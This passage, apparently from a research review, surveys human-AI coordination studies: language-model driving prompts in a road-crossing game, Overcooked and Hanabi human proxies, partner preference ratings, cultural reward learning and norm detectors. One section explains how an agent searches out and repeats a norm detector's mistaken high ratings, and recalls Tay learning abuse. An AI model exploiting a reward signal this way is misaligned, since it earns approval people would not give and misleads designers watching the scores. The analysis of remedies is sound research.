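- HSN adds the three principles to Base, along with the current entropy and SVO figures.

The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers took 6,924 moments from the human games when a player had sped up, slowed down or held their speed, and let a model take over for two seconds. The other player's movements were recorded, so they couldn't change in response to the model. The LSTM network then estimated the chances of a crash and of crossing first.

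The HSN prompt reduced the estimated crash risk below that of the human players, with the smallest loss in the chance of crossing first. The RA prompt made all five models brake more and accelerate less. Asking the models for a prediction first made little difference to their behaviour.

When the researchers tested DeepSeek with different combinations of the principles, each principle reduced the estimated crash risk on its own, and all three together reduced it most. Adding advantage awareness to one of the others sometimes didn't reduce the risk further. It mattered more when copies of the same policy played each other, and versions without it scored lower in that setting.

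These estimates come from the same network that supplied the entropy figures in the HSN prompt, so they are not an independent check. The other prompts also gave the models less information.

All four prompts, as printed, overstate the penalties for changing speed. Under the game's rules, a car loses about 5.6 points for accelerating by 1 metre per second, but the prompts give the figure as 22. The braking penalty is also four times too high. These errors would favour holding speed, and with the Base prompt DeepSeek did so 66.5% of the time. The HSN prompt contained the same errors but also included instructions on when to speed up or slow down, so some of its advantage may come from counteracting them.

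Language models also differ in how they drive. According to ZDNet Korea's *챗GPT가 운전대를 잡으면…한 대는 겁쟁이, 한 대는 폭주족 됐다*, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested two older models in a simulated merging task. OpenAI's o3 never crashed but left very large gaps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro crashed in about a quarter of its runs. Prompt changes that helped one model did not reliably help the other. In the crossing game, the HSN prompt gave four of the five models a more balanced mix of actions than Base did, though Llama still braked more than the human players.

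### Live games with people

For live play, the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. They then recruited 24 new adults, who each played 72 games, 18 with each network. Participants believed they might be playing one another.

The network trained on HSN decisions earned a joint score nearly four times that of the Base network and 43% above that of two people playing together. Its human partners averaged 68 points, more than with any other network. The other figures in the table are estimates calculated from the percentages and individual participants' scores that Yang and colleagues report.

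| Players | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and a person | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| SCoT and a person | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| RA and a person | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| HSN and a person | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Two people | – | 41 each | 83 |

The agent also scored 24% higher than a person playing another person. But its human partners gained more, probably because it often let them go first.

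Crashes make the difference between the joint scores look larger. If every game without a crash earned the pair 130 points, a joint score of 30 would mean that they crashed in 26% of games, a score of 83 in 12%, and a score of 119 in 3%. The "nearly four times" figure therefore partly reflects how badly the Base network played.

The comparison with RA seems more informative. By these estimates, most of the benefit came from caution. Telling the model to be afraid of a crash achieved about 85% of the improvement over Base and was enough to beat human pairs by about 28%. The three principles added another 12% to the joint score, which is still useful, particularly because the HSN agent also scored 11% more for itself than the RA agent did.

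The researchers also compared the HSN network with networks cloned from the human games, none of which did as well in simulated play. The clone trained only on the best games did worst of the four, which the researchers suggest is because those games included no examples of people recovering when coordination starts to fail. This illustrates cloning's weakness in situations outside its data. Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. That conclusion is too broad, because they didn't test the combination of a human anchor and self-play that worked well for driving agents.

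### The reinforcement-learning agent

Supplementary Note 7 describes two reinforcement-learning agents, RL-Base and RL-HSN. Both started from a clone of the human players and trained for 256,000 steps against other networks, which had learned from either people or language models. At each step, RL-Base received

*r* = α_p Δ*p* - α_a *c*_act - α_s *c*_switch + α_u Δ*U*/100 - α_c *P*_crash

The terms reward progress along the path (Δ*p*) and a rise in the agent's expected score (Δ*U*). They penalise changing speed, switching between actions, and crash risk as estimated by the LSTM network. At the end of the game, the agent also receives 0.02 times its actual score.

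RL-HSN's reward has three further terms:

*r*_HSN = *r* + α_w Δ*W*/100 - α_e max(0, *E* - 5.27) - α_SVO |*S* - 90|/90

*W* is the expected joint score, *E* the cumulative entropy and *S* the sum of the two SVO angles. If *E* is 6, *S* is 75° and *W* doesn't change, the agent loses 0.0073 for the entropy and 0.0033 for the angles at that step. The table gives the weights for both agents.

| Term | RL-Base | RL-HSN |
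|---|---|---|
| Progress (α_p) | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Changing speed (α_a) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Switching actions (α_s) | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Own expected score (α_u) | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Crash risk (α_c) | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Joint expected score (α_w) | – | 0.010 |
| Entropy (α_e) | – | 0.010 |
| SVO sum (α_SVO) | – | 0.020 |

By the end of training, the estimated crash risk was about 5% for RL-HSN and 15% for RL-Base. The SVO sum settled near 90° for RL-HSN and 75° for RL-Base. Since RL-HSN's reward included both quantities, these results mainly show that the training worked.

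The researchers then ran a tournament between ten policies, with 1,000 games for each pair in each role. RL-HSN had the highest average score for itself and the highest joint score. RL-Base also did fairly well for itself, but its joint score was notably lower. Neither agent played with people, and many or all of their opponents in the tournament seem to have been networks they had trained against. The live results came from the network that copied a language model, so they aren't evidence that the reinforcement-learning agent coordinates well with humans.

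Yang and colleagues say that the comparison isolates the effect of the social norms. But RL-HSN also had twice the penalty for crash risk and 29% less reward for progress, and either change could make the agent more careful. There is also no separate term for advantage awareness, so the agent could learn about advantage only from its expected and actual scores, which RL-Base received too. The term for the joint expected score adds little, because *W* equals 150 - 400*P*_crash in these equations and rises only when the estimated crash risk falls. A better test would keep the shared weights the same and add one term at a time.

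It is also odd that RL-HSN beat RL-Base on RL-Base's own score, because an agent that has fully learned to maximise its score against a set of opponents can't be beaten on that score by an agent with other goals. RL-Base had probably not finished learning, or its rewards for progress had led it to pursue progress at the expense of the score. RL-HSN's extra terms may have worked like ordinary reward shaping, by helping the agent find a good policy sooner.

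### Are the three principles norms?

Yang and colleagues chose the principles because they were common in games with high joint scores. These games show how people coordinate well, but not what they approve of. The researchers didn't report asking participants whether any behaviour was fair or rude, and players had no way to punish one another. According to Bicchieri, a social norm requires people to believe that others expect them to follow it, and the study provides no evidence of such beliefs.

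The agent's own score also rose when it followed the principles, so they look more like conventions, which help each player predict who will go first. If the other player is clearly not going to stop, giving way is the best response because it earns about 50 points instead of a large penalty. Giving way to someone who would have stopped is more of a sacrifice. The HSN agent may have done this fairly often, but the study doesn't separate the two cases.

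Advantage awareness is the clearest example of a principle that can coordinate behaviour well without people approving of it. Under this principle, the pedestrian should be more willing to yield because a crash would hurt the pedestrian more. This is an effective way to avoid crashes, but many people would think the driver should take more care because the driver poses the greater danger. In many countries, the law requires drivers to give way at marked crossings.

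Asking people can reveal preferences that a score leaves out. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans various traffic situations and asked how a self-driving car should behave. Respondents' preferences differed significantly from pure collision avoidance, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. A designer could use answers like these to train a norm detector, then check whether its output is consistent with the three principles.

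The study also covers only one task, in which two players meet for a few seconds and can't steer, signal or make eye contact. Yang and colleagues suggest their method could extend to delivery robots and other settings, but they haven't tested the limits of 5.27 and 90° outside this game, and those values depend on its setup. The paper is still a preprint, and other researchers have to request the data.

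People might also change their behaviour once they realise that a car usually gives way. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which participants deliver pizza through city traffic, designed to test whether bystanders or the threat of a penalty affect people's willingness to step in front of automated cars. In the crossing game, participants didn't know they were playing an agent and met four different ones, so they had little chance to learn that a particular agent would let them through.

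## Testing agents with human partners and with stand-ins for them

Live trials like the road-crossing one are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test an agent with other programs first. These may include human proxies, which are models trained on human play to stand in for a person. Four measures are common:

- the joint score, which is what the agent and its partner earn together
- the cross-play score, which is the joint score with partners the agent did not train with
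- how well the agent's policy predicts recorded human moves, usually given as a cross-entropy loss
- what human partners think of the agent, based on their ratings or on whether they choose to play with it again

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose nine people in ten keep right in the corridor, and we compare three agents. The first always keeps right, the second is a clone that keeps right nine times in ten, and the third stands still until the other walker has chosen a side, then takes the matching one.

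| Agent | Score with a copy | Score with people | Loss when predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps right | 1 | 0.8 | infinite |
| Clone | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Waits, then matches | 0 | 1 | infinite |

A different agent ranks first in each column. A waiting agent gets past every partner except another waiting agent. The loss is infinite for any agent that assigns zero probability to an action people take. None of the columns measures whether people like being made to go first.

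### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. There were five kitchens:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way |
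| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a circular path between opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round |

A partner's mistake matters more in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. In one of the paper's cooperative examples, an agent chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner replies correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. In the matching competitive example, the agent prepares for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, so a mistake by the opponent raises its score to 7.

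Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing between 12 and 17 usable games in each kitchen. They split each kitchen's games in half and cloned a model from each half. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent as the best response to one clone and used the other as the human proxy for testing. In most kitchens the agent had to start with self-play, because an agent that trained with a competent clone from the beginning tended to let the clone do all the work.

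The agent trained with a clone did much better with the proxy than two other agents, one trained by self-play and one from a group of three that had trained together. Those two scored very well with their training partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone still fell short of one trained with the proxy itself, because the proxy was a different clone.

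The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play and *p* < 0.01 against the group-trained agent). In some kitchens, it also scored more with a person than two people scored together. It had less of an advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of people.

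These results leave out 41 games with faulty recordings or uncooperative participants, some of whom seemed to be getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. When the researchers included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (*p* = 0.06). People also test machines in this way outside experiments, so the second analysis is relevant too.

Carroll and colleagues offer speculative observations of the agents' behaviour that may explain why the scores differed. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and would wait there for a partner who was busy filling the other. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when fetching soup with a plate, but tended to adapt to the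 person's route when carrying onions.

### Building human proxies for Hanabi

The Overcooked proxies were simple models trained to imitate human play from a few games. For the Hanabi challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues had 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, played on hanab.live by people who used a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They released only a small sample so that other researchers couldn't train their agents on the full collection.

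They made each proxy in two stages. First they cloned the human games with an LSTM network, keeping the version that scored highest with a copy of itself. They then continued training by self-play, with the loss

L = (1 - λ) L_self-play + λ KL(clone‖proxy)

This is the version of the penalty that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used for driving. The second stage was necessary because the clones often made three wrong plays and scored zero. The table gives the range across the two proxies for each number of players.

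| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clone's average score with copies | 19.0–19.6 | 5.2–7.3 |
| Proxy's average score with copies | 22.6–23.0 | 20.9–21.2 |
| Clone's games scoring zero | 11–18% | 66–76% |
| Proxy's games scoring zero | 0.04–0.1% | 0.2–0.3% |

Self-play can raise scores by replacing human conventions with private ones, so the researchers checked for this in three ways:

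- They paired the proxies with the original clones. These teams usually either coordinated very well or failed completely, and scored higher on average than clones did with each other. This suggests that the proxies kept the clones' conventions.
- They tested the proxies on human games that neither stage had used. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their clones. The human move was among the proxy's four most likely actions 95% of the time. Three-player proxies predicted about 43% of moves.
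- They compared how often players gave hints and how much they knew about the cards they played. On both measures, the proxies were within 0.03 of the human averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The similar hint rate is weak evidence that the proxies play like people, because a proxy could give hints as often as people do but use them to convey different information. The prediction test is better evidence, and it shows that self-play made the proxies somewhat less humanlike.

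The choice of human games also affects which players the proxies represent. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that online players often abandon a game when they can no longer get a perfect score, which biases the records. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, and none scored below 13. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for human pairs on the same site. If the private games are similar to the released ones, the proxies represent successful teams with shared conventions and would be poor stand-ins for beginners.

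### Scores with the proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues tested most methods in 1,000 games with the proxies. The table gives the results they published in 2025. "Small sample" means the released games. A lower loss means better predictions of human moves.

| Method | Human games | Score, two players | Loss, two players | Score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | 1.33 | – |
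| Best response to a clone | small sample | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | small sample | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 | – | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | – | 14.38 |
| Clone | small sample | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
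| Best response to a clone | full collection | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | full collection | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 |

Among the methods that used only the small sample of human games, or none, the clone predicted human behaviour most accurately but had the lowest score. The best response to a clone scored well even though it predicted people poorly, because a good reply to a person may not be what a person would do. Predictive accuracy is therefore no substitute for testing the agent with a partner.

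DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that had no special training for Hanabi, and newer models may do much better. It played only 100 games in each setting, so its small lead with three players is weak evidence of better play.

### What proxies leave out

The proxies take account of everything that has happened in the current game, including unexpected moves, but unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next. In the Overcooked experiment, participants learned which way the self-play agent would go and kept clear of it. Carroll and colleagues think this is one reason the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. A test with proxies may therefore exaggerate the harm done by an agent's odd habits when people have time to get used to them.

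An agent can also overfit to one proxy. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planning program that worked well when it had an exact model of the proxy. When it instead used the other clone as its model, it got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing, even though both clones came from the same group of players. Loops were more likely because the planner and the proxy always chose their most likely action. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat success with one proxy as success with people.

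The proxies also have no opinion of their partners, so they can't resent an agent that ignores their hints or refuse to play with it again. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that the proxies must finally be tested in games with people, comparing both the scores and the players' experience with those from games between people.

### Can an agent do without human data?

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the clone might have helped only because it was less predictable than a self-play partner and so prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but if it is right, a varied enough set of artificial partners should work as well as a human model.

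In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested a method called Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and skill levels. They then trained a new agent as the best response to all 96, while the partners stayed fixed.

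Training with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones, rather than with fully trained ones alone, more than doubled the number of soups the Fictitious Co-Play agent and a human proxy delivered together, from 4.7 to 10.6 per game. In a trial with 114 people, the agent scored significantly more than agents trained by self-play or with a human clone, and participants strongly preferred it.

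This is good evidence that varied partners can be more useful than a weak human model. However, the clone in this comparison was trained on about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues' clone. Human data also had a small role in the new method, because the researchers chose which agents to try with people partly by testing them with a human proxy and other partners.

Other-Play, a method from 2020, is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The designer lists the game's symmetries, such as the interchangeable colours in Hanabi, and the method prevents agents from depending on a particular choice between equivalent options. An agent shouldn't then learn, for example, that a red hint means "play your newest card". *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected published scores for Other-Play and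 for a strong self-play agent.

| Agent | With a copy | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong self-play agent | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Scores with other agents barely indicate how badly the self-play agent does with people. The human trial was small, with one game per agent and only two arrangements of the deck, so the exact difference is uncertain.

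#### Which conventions it can recover

In the corridor, left and right are symmetric. An Other-Play agent that must choose before seeing its partner move can only choose at random, for an average score of 0. Fictitious Co-Play does no better, because about half of its training partners keep left and half keep right. The agent can learn to follow the other person if the corridor is long enough to see which side that person is on. An agent trained without human data can therefore learn to adapt to a convention it can observe before acting, but it cannot learn in advance which convention people use.

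This probably explains why Fictitious Co-Play did well in Overcooked but averaged only 14.01 in two-player Hanabi, even with 144 training partners. Overcooked players can see which way their partner is walking, but Hanabi players have to interpret hints, and there are far more possible codes than training partners. Even in Lerer and Peysakhovich's game with three landmarks and 20 symbols, 32 partners would cover at most 0.5% of the 6,840 codes. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, so a larger attempt might do better.

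Off-Belief Learning is the strongest case for the rival view. It starts with an agent that uses only the literal information in the game and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. The next agent learns to play with a partner like this, and the process can repeat for several levels. The resulting conventions have some basis in the rules, which may be why the agent did so well with the two-player proxies without having seen a human game. The best response trained on the full human collection scored about 1.5 points more, but it needed about 100,000 human games.

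None of these methods gives an agent an incentive to learn a norm that lowers the score, because all the training partners play for points. Personal preferences cause similar difficulties. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which produced worthless soups. To address this, the paper includes training partners with such preferences, even when they score lower. The designer still has to guess which preferences people might have.

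Later methods have tried to make the training partners more varied, or to adapt during play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains with a diverse set of conventions. In a test with 25 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score more than people did with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). About 47% of the situations it met had a probability above 50% of fitting one of the known conventions. The higher score is encouraging, but it comes from one kitchen and is only just significant.

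*CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to coordinate with a partner based on the partner's observed behaviour so far. Its human trial pairs each participant with seven agents in each of three kitchens. If adaptive methods like this and ConventionPlay work well with people, they will reduce the need for human data in games where a few mistakes are acceptable while the agent learns about its partner.

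### What partners prefer

People don't necessarily like playing with an agent that scores well. In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 people each play three games of Hanabi with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions, including those about trust and understanding. The exception was a question about mental workload.

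One player scored a total of 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another complained that Other-Play ignored hints: "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players may expect an agent to follow the usual conventions, which would explain this difference, but many of the participants were experienced and the study compared only two agents.

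Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the test with 241 people and eight agents. The three agents that used Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so learned agents can be popular without any human training data. Other-Play and a similar agent got low ratings, although they had scored best when paired with a range of other AI agents.

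Players' scores with an agent correlated only weakly with the teamwork ratings (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Agents' average scores in games with other AI agents barely correlated with the ratings (0.05). Measures of how varied an agent's actions were correlated somewhat more strongly, at up to 0.30. But without the random agent, each of these AI-only measures had just seven values, one per agent. Variety may have correlated with the ratings only because the Off-Belief agents had varied actions and people liked them for other reasons.

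The study gives clearer evidence that people dislike obvious mistakes. Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards 1 percentage point more often would lower the rating by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because none of the seven agents discarded such cards more than about 0.5% of the time in games with other agents.

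Hanabi partners share one score, so these ratings can't show how people react to selfishness. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a mixed-motive game called Coins. Each player has a colour and earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Leaving that coin means giving up a point, as stopping to help does in the corridor.

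Some agents were trained to be selfish and others to be prosocial, valuing the other player's reward as much as their own. Clumsy versions replaced half of their actions with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people played with the agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent they seemed. In the first two studies, participants said which agents they preferred. In the third, they said whether they wanted to play the next round with the same agent or alone. The table gives the percentage of variation in preferences that each measure explained.

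| Study | Player's own score | Perceived warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 36% | 44% |
| Stated preference, no negative points | 21% | 50% |
| Choice to play again | 10% | 24% |

Players found the prosocial agents warmer and preferred them. One player reported feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent. Comparing ratings with score as predictors of preference is slightly biased towards the ratings, because players may call an agent warm because they enjoyed playing with it. However, warmth also predicted whether players chose to play with an agent again, a choice that made them act on their opinion.

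Perceived competence counted slightly against an agent in the first two studies and made no significant difference in the third, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. This may be partly because a competent selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins. Players did prefer the less competent selfish agent to the more competent one.

Researchers often write their own questions for such studies, which makes the results hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard rating scales using data from 409 people. In its Hanabi study, 94 participants each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a reinforcement-learning agent. The games with another person provide a baseline that the Coins and earlier Hanabi preference studies lacked, which is useful because people may also frustrate one another.

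## Wrong labels, other groups and changing norms

Asking people to rate an agent is slow, so during training the agent usually gets its approval scores from a norm detector. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, whether or not people would approve of it. Even a very accurate detector can therefore be a poor guide, because the agent may find and repeat the few actions that the detector wrongly approves.

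### How an agent finds a detector's mistakes

Suppose people rate stopping to gather a colleague's papers at 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the detector agrees. The agent could also do thousands of odd things that nobody does and the training data doesn't cover. The detector correctly rates almost all of these low, but it rates one in every 1,000 at 9 when people would rate it at 1. The agent tries some odd actions at random, then settles on the action the detector rates highest.

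| Odd actions tried | Chance of finding a mistake | Average detector rating | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7.02 | 6.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.19 | 6.43 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.26 | 3.21 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The detector is right about 99.9% of the odd actions in every row. Its ratings of the agent rise as the agent searches more, so a designer who watched only those ratings would think training was going well. An agent choosing from a few dozen listed actions may never come across one of the detector's mistakes, but one that can type any command has far more chances to. Such mistakes may be why Ammanabrolu and colleagues' text-adventure agent became more harmful when they rewarded it using a small detector, although inaccurate ratings of ordinary actions could have had the same effect.

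Several remedies would help in this example, though each has a limit:

- The designer can cap the rating at 7, so that the odd action scores no more than helping does. If the odd action is also quicker, the agent will still choose it.
- The designer can penalise departures from an anchor policy. If the clone helps half the time and gives the odd action a probability of one in a million, any λ above about 0.15 cancels the 2 extra points. But a clone's probabilities are unreliable in situations that people never reach, and the penalty also discourages good ideas that nobody has had yet.
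- The agent can receive the lower of two detectors' ratings. If their mistakes are independent, only one odd action in a million gets a 9 from both. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, one in 2,000 does, and the agent only has to search twice as long. The language models that Strimling and colleagues tested did tend to make the same errors.
- People can rate the agent's highest-scoring actions, and the designer can retrain the detector on their answers. This corrects the mistakes the agent has found so far, but each new round of training may uncover others.

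An agent can also exploit a rule that the detector has learned correctly. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, imagine a plate of cookies with a sign saying "Take One". Someone who invites colleagues to take one each, then carries off the plate with the rest, has technically obeyed the sign. But this person has ignored the spirit of the norm, meaning the unstated purposes and limits that help people apply it in new circumstances. In a real case from Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting at a crossing blocked the kerb ramp, so a person in a wheelchair couldn't get off the road.

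Arnold and Scheutz argue that praise and blame may not convey the reason for a norm, so learning from examples has to be combined with explicit reasoning. A model trained on text may pick up some of these reasons, but an agent can't recover them if it is trained only on a single number from a detector. Scheutz and Little add that an agent with explicit norms can cite them and recognise when two conflict, while a learned policy contains only choices of action.

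### Common, approved and right

A behavioural clone predicts what people commonly do, and ratings or sanctions are evidence of what a group approves of. A detector based on either can be accurate without showing what is right, since a whole office could approve of never helping the cleaner.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that an agent that only learns existing norms depends on being lucky in its teachers. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, or arriving at a true belief by good fortune. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to. Within a day it was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down. A system that relies only on examples to learn that cruelty is wrong would have learned that cruelty is right if it had been given the opposite examples.

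Olson's solution is to give the system a few moral first principles, such as not harming people, that training cannot override. He proposes a test based on questionnaires from developmental psychology. Researchers would train a system on ordinary judgements, then on the same judgements reversed, with new exceptions such as a claim that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. The system should change its answers about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but keep its answers about harm. Olson does not carry out the test in the paper.

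Someone still has to choose the principles. Olson takes seriously the objection that this only gives the designers' word a higher status than everyone else's. Sorting morals from conventions isn't neutral either. Olson lists a boy entering a girls' bathroom as a breach of convention, and many people would disagree. He also accepts that a convention can become a moral norm when there are moral reasons to coordinate, as with driving on the right.

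One reply to Olson is that a detector is meant to describe one group's norms, not to settle ethics. The economist Gillian Hadfield takes a similar position in *Alignment is social*. She uses "normative" to mean only that a group classifies some actions as acceptable and others as unacceptable. She treats whether AI agents should be allowed to change those norms as a separate question, which people have to answer through their own institutions.

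This defence works for a detector that only measures norms, since it should predict a group's rules accurately even when they are unfair. It is not enough once the designer puts the detector's output into an agent's reward, because the agent then acts on the unfair rule. Olson's paper suggests that a system can treat a hateful post as evidence of what some people think should be done, without using it to decide what to do itself. In a game, the designer could train the detector on the group's judgements and add a separate filter, like the one that stopped Pac-Man eating ghosts, for acts that the agent must avoid whatever the group thinks. The designer would still be imposing a moral view, but other people could read it and object.

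### Learning generosity from two groups

If a detector describes one group, the designer has to know how that group differs from others. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Culturally-attuned AI* whether agents could learn such a difference from play. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of Overcooked in which each cook has a separate kitchen and score.

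The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further. The left-hand cook can put an onion on a shared counter for the other to use, but this takes time away from making their own soups, which earn 10 points each. Participants played three one-minute rounds, always with a program as their partner, though they didn't know this. In the first and third rounds they were on the left, and the partner regularly called for help. In the second they were on the right, and half of them had a partner that gave them onions.

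In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for each group from 2,958 first-round onion deliveries, 476 of which went to the other cook. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. In six new kitchen layouts, the reward learned from Latino participants always favoured more sharing than the one learned from White participants.

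Oliveira and colleagues also tried the rewards in a different game, where an agent repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer player. They converted the rewards by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The agent using the Latino group's reward donated more often, as one would expect from its larger reward for the other player having money. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether the agents matched either group. The researchers suggest testing this, and say that a mismatch would mean the agents were culturally misaligned.

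The experiment shows that inverse reinforcement learning can learn a difference in average behaviour and apply it in new layouts, but it is much weaker evidence about culture. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the groups also differed politically. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning may both have influenced sharing. Sharing also overlapped heavily between the groups, since the 0.10 gap between their averages was less than half the standard deviation within either group. Participants received a flat payment of about $2, so sharing reduced their points but not their pay.

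The researchers recorded what people did, not what they believed others expected of them, so Latino participants may have been following a norm of sharing, or more of them may have felt generous. An agent that chose how to behave based on a person's ethnicity would be wrong about many individuals. How someone has recently been treated might be a better guide. People whose partner had helped them in the second round shared significantly more in the third than in the first, while the difference between the ethnic groups was no longer significant.

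### Models that expect too much punishment

An agent that follows norms to avoid punishment has to predict when people will punish. A designer could use a language model to make these predictions, but *Beyond Right and Wrong* found that six models predicted more punishment than people did. The researchers, including Bicchieri, built a dataset called NormReact from 450 everyday norm violations described on Reddit. They asked 871 people what an observer would do and should do about each violation. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender and informing an authority.

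People's answers depended strongly on how well the observer knew the offender.

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller open-source models. They chose gossip and verbal confrontation too often, although four of them moved towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger. The open-source models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models switched from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

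The models also underestimated how often observers feel implicated. People expected close friends and relatives to feel shame or guilt about 19% of the time, compared with 4% to 11% for the models. The researchers argue that these feelings lead people to make amends or speak privately to the offender, so a model that omits them makes groups' enforcement of norms look harsher than it is.

The human answers are also predictions, since nobody recorded how observers reacted to a real violation. The study therefore shows that models predict more punishment than people do, but people's predictions may also be wrong.

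The damage from this bias depends on how the designer uses the predictions. If the real chance of a scolding is 40% but the model predicts 70%, the agent that stops to help only when the predicted chance is above 60% will help when it otherwise wouldn't, which is harmless. But an agent rewarded for punishing in line with the group would start scolding people whom everyone else would leave alone.

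### Agents that follow the majority

When many agents share a space, they may copy one another instead of learning from people. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied this with groups of agents built on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw all the others' current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, but with most models they tended to pick the more popular option.

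Their choices fit a model that physicists use for magnets. In its standard form, the probability that an agent chooses option A is

*P*(A) = (1 + tanh(β*m*)) / 2

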